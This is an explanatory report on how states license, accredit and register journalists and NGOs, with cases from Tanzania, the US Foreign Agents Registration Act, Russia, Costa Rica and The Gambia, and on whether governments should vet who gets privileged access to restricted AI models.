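# State accreditation of press and NGOs as a tool of political control, and what it implies for access to AI

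## How states license, register and accredit journalists and NGOs

State accreditation of the press and of non-governmental organizations (NGOs) is one of several legal powers governments use to decide which journalists and civic groups may work, enter official places, attend official meetings or receive certain funds. Nearly every government has some such power. Some uses are practical, such as allocating limited seats in a parliament's press gallery or letting some reporters into a crime scene that police have closed off. Governments also use these powers to get rid of critics, sometimes under the same statute. The powers most affect oversight bodies, meaning news organizations, NGOs and research groups that investigate those who hold power. The issue extended to artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when the US government began helping to choose who may use certain AI models before the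 public can.

John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644) attacked the English Parliament's licensing of printers, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution later barred Congress from abridging the freedom of the press. The licensing of individual journalists owes more to the decades after the Second World War, when many newly independent states wanted the press to help build a nation. Strasser (2010), in *Registering Reporters*, examined the rules of roughly 100 countries and found that about a quarter of their governments required journalists to have a licence. The count includes governments that only set a minimum age or level of schooling, and it is sixteen years old, so it gives only a sense of scale.

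### Licensing, accreditation, registration, designation and funding

Licensing means that nobody may practise an activity without state permission. Yemen licensed journalists when Strasser wrote. To work as one, a person had to be a Yemeni national aged at least 21, with no criminal record and either a qualification or three years' experience.

Accreditation is official approval that gives a person or group access to a place, event, body or resource closed to others. The United Nations, for example, grants some NGOs "consultative status", which lets their representatives attend and address certain meetings.

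Registration means entry on an official list. It may be a formality, or it may bring duties, labels and penalties. Most charities in England and Wales must register with the Charity Commission once their income passes £5,000 a year, and few people regard that as a threat to civic life. Foreign-agent laws are much more burdensome. They require people or groups with foreign funding or other foreign links to register and label themselves as serving foreign interests.

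Designation means that the state puts a person or organization on an official list without their application or consent. Russia's 2012 foreign-agent law began to work this way after 2014, when the justice ministry gained the power to list NGOs that had never applied.

States can also control NGOs and news outlets through their funding. In India, an NGO needs the home ministry's approval to accept donations from abroad. A state can use its own spending to favour friendly outlets. In its General Comment No. 34 (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, warned governments against using subsidies and official advertising to impede free expression.

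### The five steps

Licensing, registration and accreditation follow much the same sequence. The state defines a category, decides who falls in it, attaches a benefit or a burden, monitors conduct, and then renews or revokes the status. At each step officials have some discretion, meaning the rules let them decide cases without fixed criteria. Tanzania's *Media Services Act, 2016*, contains the whole sequence. Parliament amended the act in 2023, but its central rule on journalists is still in force.

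States first define whom the law covers. The 2016 Act defines a journalist as a person "accredited as journalist under this Act" who gathers, edits or presents news for a mass medium. This definition is circular, because someone who does all of that work without accreditation is not legally a journalist. According to the Daily News' *JAB warns unaccredited journalists, initiates crackdown*, regulations extend the duty to be accredited to freelance writers, photographers and programme producers as well as editors and reporters. Whoever drafts the definition has discretion at this stage, and a government can usually rewrite regulations without going back to parliament. In NGO laws, the vague term is often "political activity", which may mean running candidates or publishing a report on prisons.

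In Tanzania, the Journalists Accreditation Board decides who qualifies for accreditation. The minister appointed all seven of its members under the 2016 text. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom organization, reports in CPJ's *Submission to the Fourth Cycle of the United Nations Universal Periodic Review* (2026) that the regulations require a higher-education qualification. In July 2026 the board's chair said it had rejected 141 applications for failing to meet the criteria, according to *Tanzania’s media accreditation board begins regional crackdown on unqualified journalists* (2026) in The Citizen, a Dar es Salaam newspaper.

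A diploma requirement gives officials less discretion than a test of good character would, but the board still has to judge which institutions count and which foreign degrees are equivalent. A fixed criterion can also shut out competent people. Deodatus Balile, who chairs the Tanzania Editors Forum, objected that nobody can tell reporters who have worked in newsrooms since 1989 to go back and start a diploma. The board has made one concession on this point, lifetime accreditation for veteran journalists who were 50 or older in 2016.

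The benefit or burden varies widely between systems. In Tanzania, journalists need accreditation to work at all, and CPJ notes that practising without it can bring a prison sentence. In other systems the benefit is a seat at a briefing or an early copy of some statistics, and the burden may be an annual audit or a compulsory label on every publication. Officials gain discretion through the conditions they can attach. For example, the U.S. Supreme Court case *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned an ordinance that allowed the mayor of Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, to grant yearly permits for newspaper vending racks on public property, subject to any further terms the mayor deemed "necessary and reasonable".

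Supervision follows approval. Tanzania's board enforces a code of ethics, and the 2016 text also obliges media houses to avoid information that would hinder the government's management of the economy. An accurate story about a failing state bank could breach that clause. Officials also choose whom to inspect and when. CPJ reports that in October 2025, weeks before a general election, the authorities in semi-autonomous Zanzibar accused at least 11 media houses of operating without licences. The timing is suspicious, though it does not show that the accusations were false.

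A Tanzanian press card expires after a set period and must be renewed. The accreditation board may also cancel accreditation for "gross professional misconduct", and under the 2016 text a journalist whom it suspends or strikes off cannot work as a journalist for at least three months. Appeals go first to the minister, who appoints the board, and then to the High Court. On 18 July 2025 the board banned four presenters at the radio station Mjini FM from practising, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania’s journalists’ accreditation board cracks down on unregistered scribes*. An official who wants to avoid the publicity of a ban can instead delay a renewal application.

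Discretion can have effects even if no official ever abuses it, because people who fear a penalty or the loss of a benefit restrain themselves. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it was central to the Lakewood case. The Plain Dealer, a Cleveland newspaper, sued over the ordinance itself without ever applying for a permit, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for it, by four votes to three, on the mayor's discretion. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that unchecked licensing power intimidates speakers "even if the discretion and power are never actually abused". A paper that depends on street sales has a reason to endorse the mayor, or at least to criticise him less, while its application is pending. Because permits ran for only a year, the mayor could judge each applicant by what it had already printed.

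Brennan added that if a rule has no criteria, a court can hardly tell a proper refusal from a vindictive one, since the official can always find a respectable reason afterwards. The Lakewood ordinance did require the mayor to give reasons for a refusal, but the majority held that this was not enough. These arguments are about incentives and do not measure how much speech is lost. That is hard to count, because when an editor drops a story there is no official refusal on record.

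### Permission to work and permission to enter

Some systems require approval to do the work at all, while others require it only for certain kinds of access, such as entry to a ministry's press room. A reporter who can't get into the press room can still telephone officials, read documents, talk to people outside and publish the result. Where a licence is required, a reporter without one commits an offence by doing any of that professionally.

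The UN Human Rights Committee regards general state systems for registering or licensing journalists as incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but it accepts limited accreditation where journalists need it for privileged access to particular places or events. The *Joint Declaration* (2003) by the free-expression envoys of the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Organization of American States (OAS) took the same position earlier. It added that no authority should withdraw accreditation solely because of the content of a journalist's work.

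A scheme's name does not reliably show its type. Tanzania's law uses the word "accreditation" throughout, but section 19 forbids anyone to practise journalism without it, so it is a licence as this report uses the term.

Even a credential that only controls access can affect what journalists are able to report. Wihbey, in *Credentialing Issues*, a 2019 encyclopedia entry, describes an official press credential as a document that lets a journalist enter a space or do something without following the rules for the general public. Officials in liberal democracies usually justify such credentials by citing limited space or security. But a credential can also give access to behind-the-scenes briefings and data that are not yet public, and a journalist who is refused one may have to drop a story if the facts are not available elsewhere. In France, a credential also affects employment, because agreements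 between media owners and unions have made a press card necessary for a long-term job in news.

Refusals are common even where journalists don't need a licence. Wihbey cites a 2014 survey of more than 1,000 media producers in the United States, of whom one in five had at some point failed to get a credential they sought. Freelancers, photographers and people who called themselves activists fared worse than others. Some of those refusals must have been reasonable, because space is limited. Still, the pattern suggests that gatekeepers are most comfortable with applicants backed by a large employer, and much investigative work comes from people without that backing.

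### When the approver is under investigation

When a state approves journalists or NGOs, the approving body, or the government it answers to, may be what they are investigating. A health ministry that accredits health reporters therefore has an interest in who they are, as does an interior ministry that registers the NGOs that visit its prisons. This conflict of interest seldom arises when states license surgeons, pilots or electricians, which few people see as a threat to liberty.

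This conflict of interest is unusually visible in Tanzania. As parliament passed it, the 2016 act made the government's chief spokesman responsible for licensing newspapers and coordinating government advertising, and gave him a seat on the board that accredits journalists. When the information minister set up the board, the appointees included the chief government spokesperson, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania establishes Journalists Accreditation Board*. None of this proves that any particular refusal was political. The board says, in the Daily News report, that accreditation protects the dignity and integrity of the profession and does not restrict press freedom. Some Tanzanian editors share the worry about standards, and one told The Citizen in July 2026 that every corner of the industry should have competent journalists. But outsiders may be unable to tell a refusal meant to raise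 standards from one meant to suppress a story, and in Tanzania the people best placed to know the difference work for the government.

The conflict can distort approvals as well as refusals. An official who is free to choose may accredit mostly friendly outlets, or GONGOs, government-organized groups that present themselves as independent. Private gatekeepers face the same temptation. Wihbey points out that sports and entertainment businesses write their own credential rules and can use them to influence coverage.

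### AI models for selected users

Access of this kind now matters for AI. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It was the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI has reserved unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary framework in which US officials and developers together choose "trusted partners" for early access. Privileged AI access is use of a model, or of some of its functions, that the general public does not have, and oversight bodies may come to need it. A newspaper might want to test a company's assurance that its model cannot help an attacker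 break into a hospital network. An NGO might want to check an agency's claim that a flaw in a public system is harmless. Without the model, they would have to rely on the company, the agency or an organization that those two had approved. The question is whether control over access to models will develop as control over press cards and NGO registers has, and which rules would make that less likely.

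### Vet, forbid or limit

There are roughly three views on these powers. Supporters of vetting argue that some access is dangerous, that impostors and covert foreign agents exist, and that the government is the proper authority to check applicants. Opponents argue that a government should have no say over who scrutinises it, however good its reasons sound. Others accept accreditation only where space is scarce or the hazard is real, provided that the criteria are public and narrow and a court can review each decision.

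Much of the disagreement is about facts. The limiters' case depends on narrow rules staying narrow after a change of government or a security scare, and on courts ruling before a refused applicant runs out of money. If such rules tend to widen, or if judgments come too late, the case for forbidding them grows stronger. Those who would vet have to show that officials can tell a dangerous applicant from an inconvenient one, and that the groups they approve keep criticising them. Those who would forbid have to explain what to do when the thing applicants want access to really could hurt people. All three also need to know how large the effects are, since a power that silences one outlet in a hundred calls for a different remedy from one that silences half.

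## The case for state vetting

Supporters of vetting can point to groups that hid their foreign backing. The Kashmiri American Council, a US nonprofit, said that Kashmiris ran it and Americans funded it. Court documents indicated that Pakistan's intelligence service funded it, according to FARA.us, a website run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. The council's director lobbied from 1990 until 2011, when he pleaded guilty to concealing a payment from Pakistan. During those two decades, members of Congress who listened to him could not easily have known whom he represented.

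In a more recent case, an American consultant who worked openly for Qatar's embassy set up a separate company, Yemen Watch, with an associate. Its $773,000 campaign of articles, films and mailings attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar's rival. According to the Justice Department's *Recent Cases*, the foreign government financed the company separately and the consultant ran it covertly. In 2024, both men agreed to pay fines.

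On this view, voters should know who pays for advocacy, and the state should make the payers identify themselves. An argument for an arms sale may be sound even if the buyer wrote it, but readers who know that will check it more carefully. A Justice Department brochure, reproduced in Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), says that foreign governments' efforts to influence US policy "are legal—if they are transparent". A late 2024 analysis in the law forum Just Security is hostile to most foreign-agent laws, but it concedes that every country may guard against foreign interference and oversee foreign funding of nonprofits. India's Supreme Court went further in 2022, when it held that nobody has an absolute right to receive foreign donations.

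Disclosure can also help people who investigate the powerful. ACDC's *The Leniency Lobby* (2026) compiled 3,002 filings that foreign agents had made in the United States since 2013. It identified 197 individuals abroad who had hired such agents and rated 70 of them high-risk. Without a compulsory register, that research would have depended on leaks.

### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires these filings. Congress passed it in 1938 after its own investigations uncovered German-funded propaganda meant to keep the United States neutral in the coming war, according to Pousadela's (2025) history of foreign-agent laws for CIVICUS, an alliance of civic groups. Legislators hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter such propaganda, in the words of a House report of the time quoted in FARA.us' *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration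 Act Rules*. They chose publicity over a ban, and the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) notes that the act still prohibits no specific activity.

The statute, which the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act* sets out in full, has a two-part test. First, a person must act as the employee or representative of a "foreign principal", or "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of one. Foreign principals include governments and parties, but also companies, associations and private people abroad. Second, the person must, in the United States, engage in political activity in the principal's interest, do public relations or handle money for it, or represent it before US officials. "Political activity" includes any attempt to sway a section of the public on US policy. A foreign grant does not by itself make an American NGO an agent,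 but one that came with instructions to campaign for a particular bill probably would.

An agent must register within ten days, hand over contracts and details of recent payments, and file an update every six months. Anything the agent publishes for the principal must conspicuously name the principal, and anyone may read the agent's filings. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

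The Congressional Research Service counts eight exemptions from registration under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), including those for diplomats, private trade, religious and academic work, and lawyers in court. Lobbyists for private foreign clients may register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 instead, and many apparently do, since FARA.us' *Origins and Purpose* dates a sharp fall in FARA registrations to that law. A separate clause excludes American news organizations from the definition of an agent if US citizens own at least 80 percent and no foreign principal finances them or determines any of their policies. A nonprofit newsroom partly funded by grants from a European foundation therefore cannot rely on the clause and would have to argue that it takes no orders or requests from the foundation.

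Prosecutors rarely used the act for most of its history. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*, Hickey counted seven criminal prosecutions between 1966 and 2016. Russian interference in the 2016 election led prosecutors to use the act more often, and Pousadela counts 21 criminal cases from 2017 to 2024. In a February 2025 memorandum, the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. They then cited the memorandum when they dropped the foreign-agent counts against Henry Cuellar, a congressman they had accused of taking bribes from an Azerbaijani energy company. President Trump later pardoned him on the remaining charges.

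Enforcement continues, though its likely targets have changed. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) describes a September 2025 presidential memorandum that directed FBI-led terrorism task forces to pursue FARA charges against NGOs and Americans with close foreign ties if they suspect them of supporting domestic terrorism. The law firm advised nonprofits with foreign funding to take note. As of May 2026, Saul Ewing, another law firm, knew of no prosecutions resulting from the memorandum. That same month, a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of failing to register. Prosecutors said he had signed a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company and lobbied US officials without disclosing it.

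In August 2026 the Justice Department said it was considering a final rule that would widen the exemptions companies and law firms use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). In September it issued a public reminder of the penalties. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* read the reminder as a possible sign of more cases. These changes were decisions by officials about whom to pursue, and Congress did not rewrite the definitions in the Foreign Agents Registration Act during any of them.

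### Charities and illicit money

Governments also defend vetting as a way to stop criminals and terrorists from moving money through charities. Charities do get used this way. In 2004 the US office of a Sudan-based charity hired Mark Siljander, a former congressman, to lobby for its removal from a Senate committee's list of charities suspected of funding terrorism. It paid him through several other nonprofits, at his instruction. He pleaded guilty in 2010 to obstructing justice and failing to register as a foreign agent.

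The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under its Recommendation 8, countries should protect non-profit organizations from abuse by terrorist financiers. FATF can't legislate, but its evaluators grade countries, and it publishes lists of those with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of them. This gives finance ministries a real reason to tighten the rules for NGOs, and it gives interior ministries that dislike NGOs a respectable excuse. Turkey's government, for example, cited FATF's standards in support of a law of December 2020. The law's title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but it let the interior minister suspend NGO officials facing terrorism-related charges.

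When FATF (2023) announced a revision of Recommendation 8 that November, it acknowledged that countries had misapplied the old version and imposed disproportionate measures, which in some cases stopped NGOs from continuing lawful work. The revised text applies only to organizations that meet FATF's definition of a non-profit, roughly those that mainly raise or hand out money for charitable and similar purposes. Governments must identify these organizations, assess the risk to them and keep any measures "focused, proportionate and risk-based". FATF expects only a small portion to face a high risk, and notes that many already have adequate controls of their own.

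A government that requires every NGO to seek approval for every foreign donation therefore can't honestly say that Recommendation 8 obliges it to. FATF's *Best Practices on Combating the Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations* is the first of its best-practice papers to include examples of how not to apply the standard. The narrower argument for checks on charities still holds after the revision of Recommendation 8, and is probably stronger. An official who has to show a specific risk can direct auditors to the few groups that handle cash in war zones and leave a prison-reform group alone.

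### The European Commission's proposal

In December 2022 Belgian police began making arrests over alleged bribes from Qatar and Morocco to members of the European Parliament. A year later the European Commission proposed a directive that would require anyone who lobbies in the EU on behalf of a non-EU government to enter a national register and keep records of the client and the money.

The Commission tried to avoid the features that had made foreign-agent laws notorious. The duty would arise from providing a lobbying service, so a general foreign grant with no lobbying attached would not trigger it. Independent authorities would supervise the registers, penalties would be administrative fines, and the text does not use the label "foreign agent". The directive was still a proposal at the start of 2026. The European Parliament and the member governments must both agree on it, and each country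 must then write it into national law. It shows how a careful drafter would design such a register, but there is no record yet of how officials would run one.

### Whether newer laws copy the American act

Governments that pass foreign-agent laws often answer criticism by citing the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Russia has done this repeatedly, and Georgia's government presented its 2025 act as a copy of FARA. The easiest way to test the comparison is to look at what makes a group register under each law. The entries below for other countries are based on Pousadela and Just Security.

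| Law or bill | What triggers registration |
|---|---|
| United States, 1938 act as amended | Acting at a foreign principal's order, request, direction or control, and doing political or similar work for it |
| Russia, 2012 | Foreign funding plus "political activity" |
| Russia, 2022 | Foreign influence in the authorities' judgement, with or without money |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2024 | Foreign funding or assets plus "political activity" |
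| Georgia, 2024 | More than 20 percent of funding from abroad |
| Slovakia, bill as it stood in 2024 | More than €5,000 a year from abroad |
| Bulgaria, bill of 2024 | More than €500 from abroad |
| European Commission proposal, 2023 | Lobbying on behalf of a non-EU government |

By this measure the claim is mostly false. An anti-corruption group in Tbilisi that got a quarter of its budget from a Swedish foundation but chose all its own projects had to register under Georgia's 2024 law. Under US law, the same group would have had a good case for not registering. The consequences of registration also differ. Pousadela notes that Russia bars people it lists as foreign agents from the civil service, teaching and organizing public assemblies, while a registered agent in the United States can still lobby.

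However, the American act is less distinct from the Russian model than its defenders suggest, and its older text was closer to that model. Until 1966, according to amendment notes in the CustomsMobile reprint of the federal code, a domestic organization could count as a foreign principal if a foreign one had "subsidized" it "directly or indirectly, in whole or in part". Congress then narrowed the act. According to the official notes to the U.S. Code, the new definition required proof of foreign connections and also of certain activities for foreign interests. Foreign funding still matters indirectly, because a person can become an agent by acting at the request of someone whom a foreign principal largely finances.

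"Request" is also a much weaker word than "control". In September 2025, a law firm used keyword searches to find 17 advisory opinions on the Justice Department's website, and the department then removed the opinions. Mayer Brown summarizes one from October 2024, in which officials told a US nonprofit to register because it planned to hold a conference abroad with a foreign organization and pay for American policymakers and journalists to attend. A government that wanted to harass NGOs could make extensive use of such reasoning.

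### The difficulty of proving control

Those who prefer a money test can reasonably reply that foreign governments seldom put their orders in writing, while a bank transfer leaves a record. The Kashmiri American Council operated for two decades before its director's conviction. Foreign control can be hard to prove even when prosecutors have the paperwork, as in the case of Bijan Rafiekian. His consulting firm took a contract in 2016 to campaign for the extradition of a Turkish cleric, and when it registered late, it listed a Dutch company as its only client. Prosecutors accused Rafiekian of hiding the Turkish government's part in the work. A jury convicted him, the trial judge threw out the verdict for lack of evidence, an appeals court restored it, and the Justice Department dropped the charges in 2023. The percentage of a group's income that comes from abroad would be far easier to establish,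 and using it as the test would leave officials less discretion.

That last advantage is real, since an accountant can apply a 20 percent rule without asking whether a group is friendly or hostile. But the test is poor at catching the people it is meant for. A front group that hides its instructions will usually hide its funding too, as the Kashmiri American Council did, whereas an NGO that publishes its grants every year is easy to list. Nebraska's brief experience suggests the same problem. The state began its own register for agents of adversary nations and foreign terrorist organizations in October 2025, and the Nebraska Attorney General (2026) reported no registrants in the first six months. There may have been no such agents in Nebraska, or they may have declined to sign up.

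The reply also can't justify the 2022 Russian law, which replaced the requirement of foreign money with "influence". Influence is easier to allege than control and harder to prove.

### A false journalist with a dangerous model

A covert lobbyist mostly harms public debate, and publicity is a reasonable remedy. The security argument for vetting access to AI models concerns a different kind of harm. A press pass admits one impostor to one building, where they can ask planted questions at a briefing or, at worst, get physically close to an official, a risk that guards are there to reduce. Someone who posed as a reporter or NGO employee to obtain a cyber-capable model with its safeguards lifted could search for weaknesses in hospital or power networks from anywhere in the world, and in many of them at once. Closing the account would stop further use, but the impostor would keep any attack code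 the model had already written.

Impostors get past private checks. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced actions against North Korean schemes to place remote technology workers with US firms, which had affected more than 70 companies. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) reports that, a month later, a grand jury charged a Russian national with identity-document fraud and with acting as an unregistered agent in a scheme to watch a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. Those charges are unproven, and neither case involved a press card or a restricted model, but the cases suggest that a newspaper's letterhead would be weak proof of identity against a determined intelligence service.

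If access must be limited, somebody has to choose who gets it, and a government can check applications against passport records, criminal records and intelligence that no AI company holds. An official who approves the wrong applicant answers to a minister, and through the minister to voters, while a company's managers answer to its owners and may have to judge an applicant who will go on to investigate them. This is a good argument for checking who an applicant is, who directs it and how well it would guard the model, but a newspaper's past coverage of the government is irrelevant to those questions.

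## The case against letting a government choose who scrutinises it

Opponents of state vetting doubt that officials who can refuse an applicant will consider only identity and security. Their argument starts with the conflict of interest seen in Tanzania, where the government helps choose the journalists who scrutinise it. This objection would hold even if officials approved everyone, because reporters would still need permission from the people they were investigating.

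The rest of the argument is mostly prediction. Opponents expect that if the criteria are vague, officials will decide doubtful cases in the government's interest and refuse critics more often than equally qualified loyalists. They also expect journalists and NGOs that have approval to soften their criticism for fear of losing it. Researchers could test the first prediction by comparing refusal rates for critical and friendly applicants, and the second by comparing what a newspaper printed in the months before a renewal with what it printed afterwards. If critics and loyalists fared alike and coverage never softened, only the objection of principle would remain, and a government might reasonably answer that a harmless conflict of interest is worth tolerating.

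Opponents add that readers don't notice the absence of a story nobody investigated, whereas patients notice when a town has too few surgeons. This is true almost by definition, and it helps explain how abuse could continue for years without a scandal. It also makes the argument hard to refute, because someone who believes it can treat either many scandals or none as support. Better evidence comes from cases where the missing reporting appears anyway, such as in exile newspapers that licensing officials cannot reach, or in the domestic press after a licensing rule ends.

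### Costa Rica's compulsory association

Stephen Schmidt had a degree in journalism and worked as a translator, copy-editor and occasional writer for the Tico Times, an English-language weekly in Costa Rica. A 1969 Costa Rican law required journalists to belong to a professional association, the Colegio de Periodistas. In June 1983 the country's Supreme Court sentenced Schmidt to three months in prison for practising journalism illegally. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which hears individual complaints against states in the region, found in 1984 that neither the law nor the sentence violated the American Convention on Human Rights.

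In *Advisory Opinion OC-5/85* (1985), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state may not reserve journalism for members of an association that admits only graduates in certain subjects. Costa Rica had already won its case, but requested the opinion to keep a promise to the Inter-American Press Association. Costa Rica rejected the Press Association's view of the law, but the judges accepted it by six votes to none, according to Zagaris (1986) in *Inter-American Court Declares Licensing of Journalists Illegal*.

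The Centre for Law and Democracy's *Toward a Media Regulatory Reform in Middle East and North Africa* (2015) sets out Costa Rica's arguments and the Court's replies. The government said that compulsory associations were the normal way to organise a profession. The judges answered that the convention specifically guarantees the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information, which is what journalists do, but gives no such guarantee to the practice of law or medicine. A ban on unlicensed journalism therefore stops people without a licence from exercising a guaranteed right.

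Costa Rica also argued that licensing would give the public more truthful information. The Court thought the public needs as much information as possible, and that a system for guaranteeing truth could be "the source of great abuse". Finally, the government argued that a strong association would protect reporters from their employers. The Court replied that a restriction must be necessary as well as useful, and that a country could protect the independence of everyone who does journalism without limiting who may do it.

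Evidence that a licensing board was fair and competent would weaken the Court's warning about abuse, which is a prediction. It would not answer the Court's point about the nature of journalism, which does not depend on how officials behave. The Court also held that an unlawful restriction on one person's expression violates everyone else's right to receive information. On that view, Schmidt's conviction also injured readers, even though they would never know what they had missed.

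An advisory opinion lacks the force of a judgment, and Costa Rica kept compulsory membership for almost ten more years, until the constitutional chamber of its Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1995. When it requested the opinion, the government told the Inter-American Court that at least ten other countries in the hemisphere had similar laws.

### The UN committee, Zimbabwe and Russia

The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34 (2011) rejects general licensing of journalists for a related reason, which is that full-time reporters share the function of journalism with bloggers and others who publish their own work. If so, any official list of journalists will leave out people who are doing journalism. The Centre for Law and Democracy gives the example of Sohaib Athar, an IT consultant in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In May 2011 Athar, who would not have been on any press register,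 posted on Twitter about a military operation nearby, and his posts were the first public report of the US raid on Osama bin Laden.

The comment interprets a treaty and did not arise from a dispute with any one state, so no government had to act on it. Tanzania, a party to the treaty, passed its licensing act five years later.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights took a softer line in 2009, when it decided a complaint about Zimbabwe's 2002 press law, which allowed only accredited journalists to work. Anyone officials had struck off the roll needed written consent from the state's media commission to take any job connected with journalism. Zimbabwe defended these rules as a matter of public order. The African Commission replied that the section on accreditation did not mention public order, and it followed the Inter-American Court in finding a violation of free expression.

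However, the African Commission also said that a state may register journalists to identify them, maintain ethics and competence, or improve their welfare. It objected to registration that aims at control. This distinction is hard to apply because it depends on the government's purpose. A government that wants control will usually say it wants higher standards, and Tanzania's board could quote the passage to defend itself.

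The African Commission asked Zimbabwe to repeal the accreditation rules, stop treating unaccredited journalism as a crime and let journalists regulate themselves. Zimbabwe kept the act until 2020, and a state media commission still accredits journalists there.

In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the freedom of association of NGOs it registered as foreign agents. The case covered 73 NGOs, including Ecodefence, an environmental group in Kaliningrad that had campaigned against a nuclear power station and was listed by the justice ministry in 2014. The judges accepted that a state may want NGO funding to be more transparent. They found a violation partly because "political activity" and "foreign funding" were such loose terms that a group could not tell in advance whether the law covered it. They also held that Russia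 had not justified the label, or the extra audits and heavy fines that came with it. Two years earlier, the EU's highest court had ruled against a Hungarian law on foreign-funded NGOs.

By the time of the Ecodefence judgment, the Council of Europe had expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had passed a law to ignore new rulings from the Court. A month after the judgment, Russia enacted the broader law, which let it apply the label to people and groups that received no foreign money. In October 2024, in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia*, the Court ruled for 107 more applicants, including individuals and media organizations as well as NGOs. It found that the authorities could apply the label without showing that anyone abroad controlled the person or group, and that the label therefore misled the public. Russia has not complied with that judgment either.

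These rulings only partly support those who would forbid state approval altogether. The Inter-American Court and the UN committee condemned general licensing of journalists, but the committee accepts limited accreditation for access, and the European Court did not rule out a better-drafted register of NGOs. The delays are better evidence for the opponents' case. Journalists and NGOs have good reason to oppose a rule before it is adopted, because a government can keep it for a decade after an international body condemns it.

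### The Gambia's draft rules

*Minister says concerns over gov't media accreditation 'misplaced'* (Bah, 2026) reports that The Gambia's information minister, Ismaila Ceesay, announced in November 2025 that all journalists would need accreditation by early 2026. The plan targeted unlicensed online outlets that compete with regulated radio, television and newspapers. An earlier government had created a national media commission by law in 2002. Resistance and legal action led to the law's repeal in 2004, according to a resolution by media groups printed in The Voice. Since the country returned to democracy in 2017, the Gambia Press Union has been the main body that accredits journalists. The Media Council, which the union set up, oversees ethics.

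The government's drafts would give much of this work to the Public Utilities Regulatory Authority (PURA), a state regulator. PURA's *Broadcasting and Online Content Regulations, 2026* (2026) would require anyone who practises journalism for a licensed broadcaster or a "designated" online outlet to register. Applicants would need to show training or equivalent experience and promise to follow PURA's codes. Registration would last two years, whereas the version the union reviewed in March required annual renewal. Some social media users with large audiences and commercial income would also have to register.

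PURA's draft *Journalists Registration Guidelines, 2026* (2026) states that nobody needs registration to practise journalism in The Gambia and that registration is not a licence. That is correct for a newspaper reporter or an independent blogger. But a radio station that used an unregistered reporter for its news could breach its own licence conditions, so in practice a radio reporter would need PURA's approval to stay in radio.

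The guidelines bar PURA from refusing registration on arbitrary or discriminatory grounds, require it to give notice and let the journalist respond before cancelling one, and allow the journalist to appeal. But other parts of the drafts give the minister and PURA discretion. The minister decides which online outlets to designate and need not consult anyone, and a designation can be valid without being published. PURA may cancel a registration for "serious or repeated breaches" of the regulations or of its code, or for failure to follow its lawful directives. Registration is valid only while the journalist works for a regulated outlet. A television reporter who resigned because an editor had killed a story would lose their registration until another station or designated site took them on.

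The Alkamba Times' *GPU Warns* (2026) describes a position paper in which the union argued that the state is a political actor and should not control entry to journalism. The union also warned that vague content standards could lead to self-censorship on subjects such as corruption. The information ministry replied that the rules were proportionate and covered only defined categories of media, in a statement reproduced in The Point's *Gov't moves to justify reason for social media regulations* (2026). Neither side's prediction has been tested, because the registration scheme has not operated.

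On 8 April, 16 media, civic and academic organizations agreed to boycott a workshop on the drafts. "That's their problem," the minister said (Jankey Ceesay, *Minister shrugs off media revolt as journalists boycott state event*, 2026). Later that month the minister told a radio programme that the government was taking journalist registration out of the draft (Ceesay, *Registration of journalists removed from new regulations*, 2026). In May the union was still urging the government to abandon the plan, and in June EU SEE's *Draft media accreditation and registration framework raises concerns over press freedom* (2026) noted that the government had not announced the withdrawal of any draft. The drafts had apparently not become law by the presidential election on 5 December.

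On the day before Gambia's presidential election, border officials held up Marie Ruwet, a journalist for Agence France-Presse, at the crossing from Senegal, according to *Présidentielle en Gambie : l'Union de la presse dénonce le blocage d'une journaliste* (Bassene, 2026). The Gambian press union, citing two immigration officers, said a government minister had ordered them to turn back foreign journalists who lacked his ministry's accreditation. By the union's account, the electoral commission had already accredited the journalists affected. Many countries ask foreign correspondents for official accreditation, and the requirement is not sinister in itself, but here it allowed a minister in the incumbent government to overrule the electoral commission on who could cover the election.

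The union has also objected to a selection process for reporters who cover events at the presidency. The intelligence service supervises the process, according to *Gambia*, a statement by the International Federation of Journalists.

### Deciding who is genuine

Supporters of vetting can accept much of this and still argue that somebody has to decide who is genuine. A court with 20 press seats cannot admit 200 people who call themselves reporters, and some of them may be there to intimidate a witness.

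Opponents can answer that nobody needs to decide who counts as a journalist when the issue is publishing. The American Convention forbids prior censorship but allows states to hold people liable afterwards for certain harms, such as damage to reputation. A court can order a libeller to pay damages without asking whether they are a real journalist. This answer is weaker when access itself is dangerous. A lawsuit after a trial comes too late to protect a witness, and it would be a poor remedy against an impostor who had already used a restricted AI model to attack a hospital.

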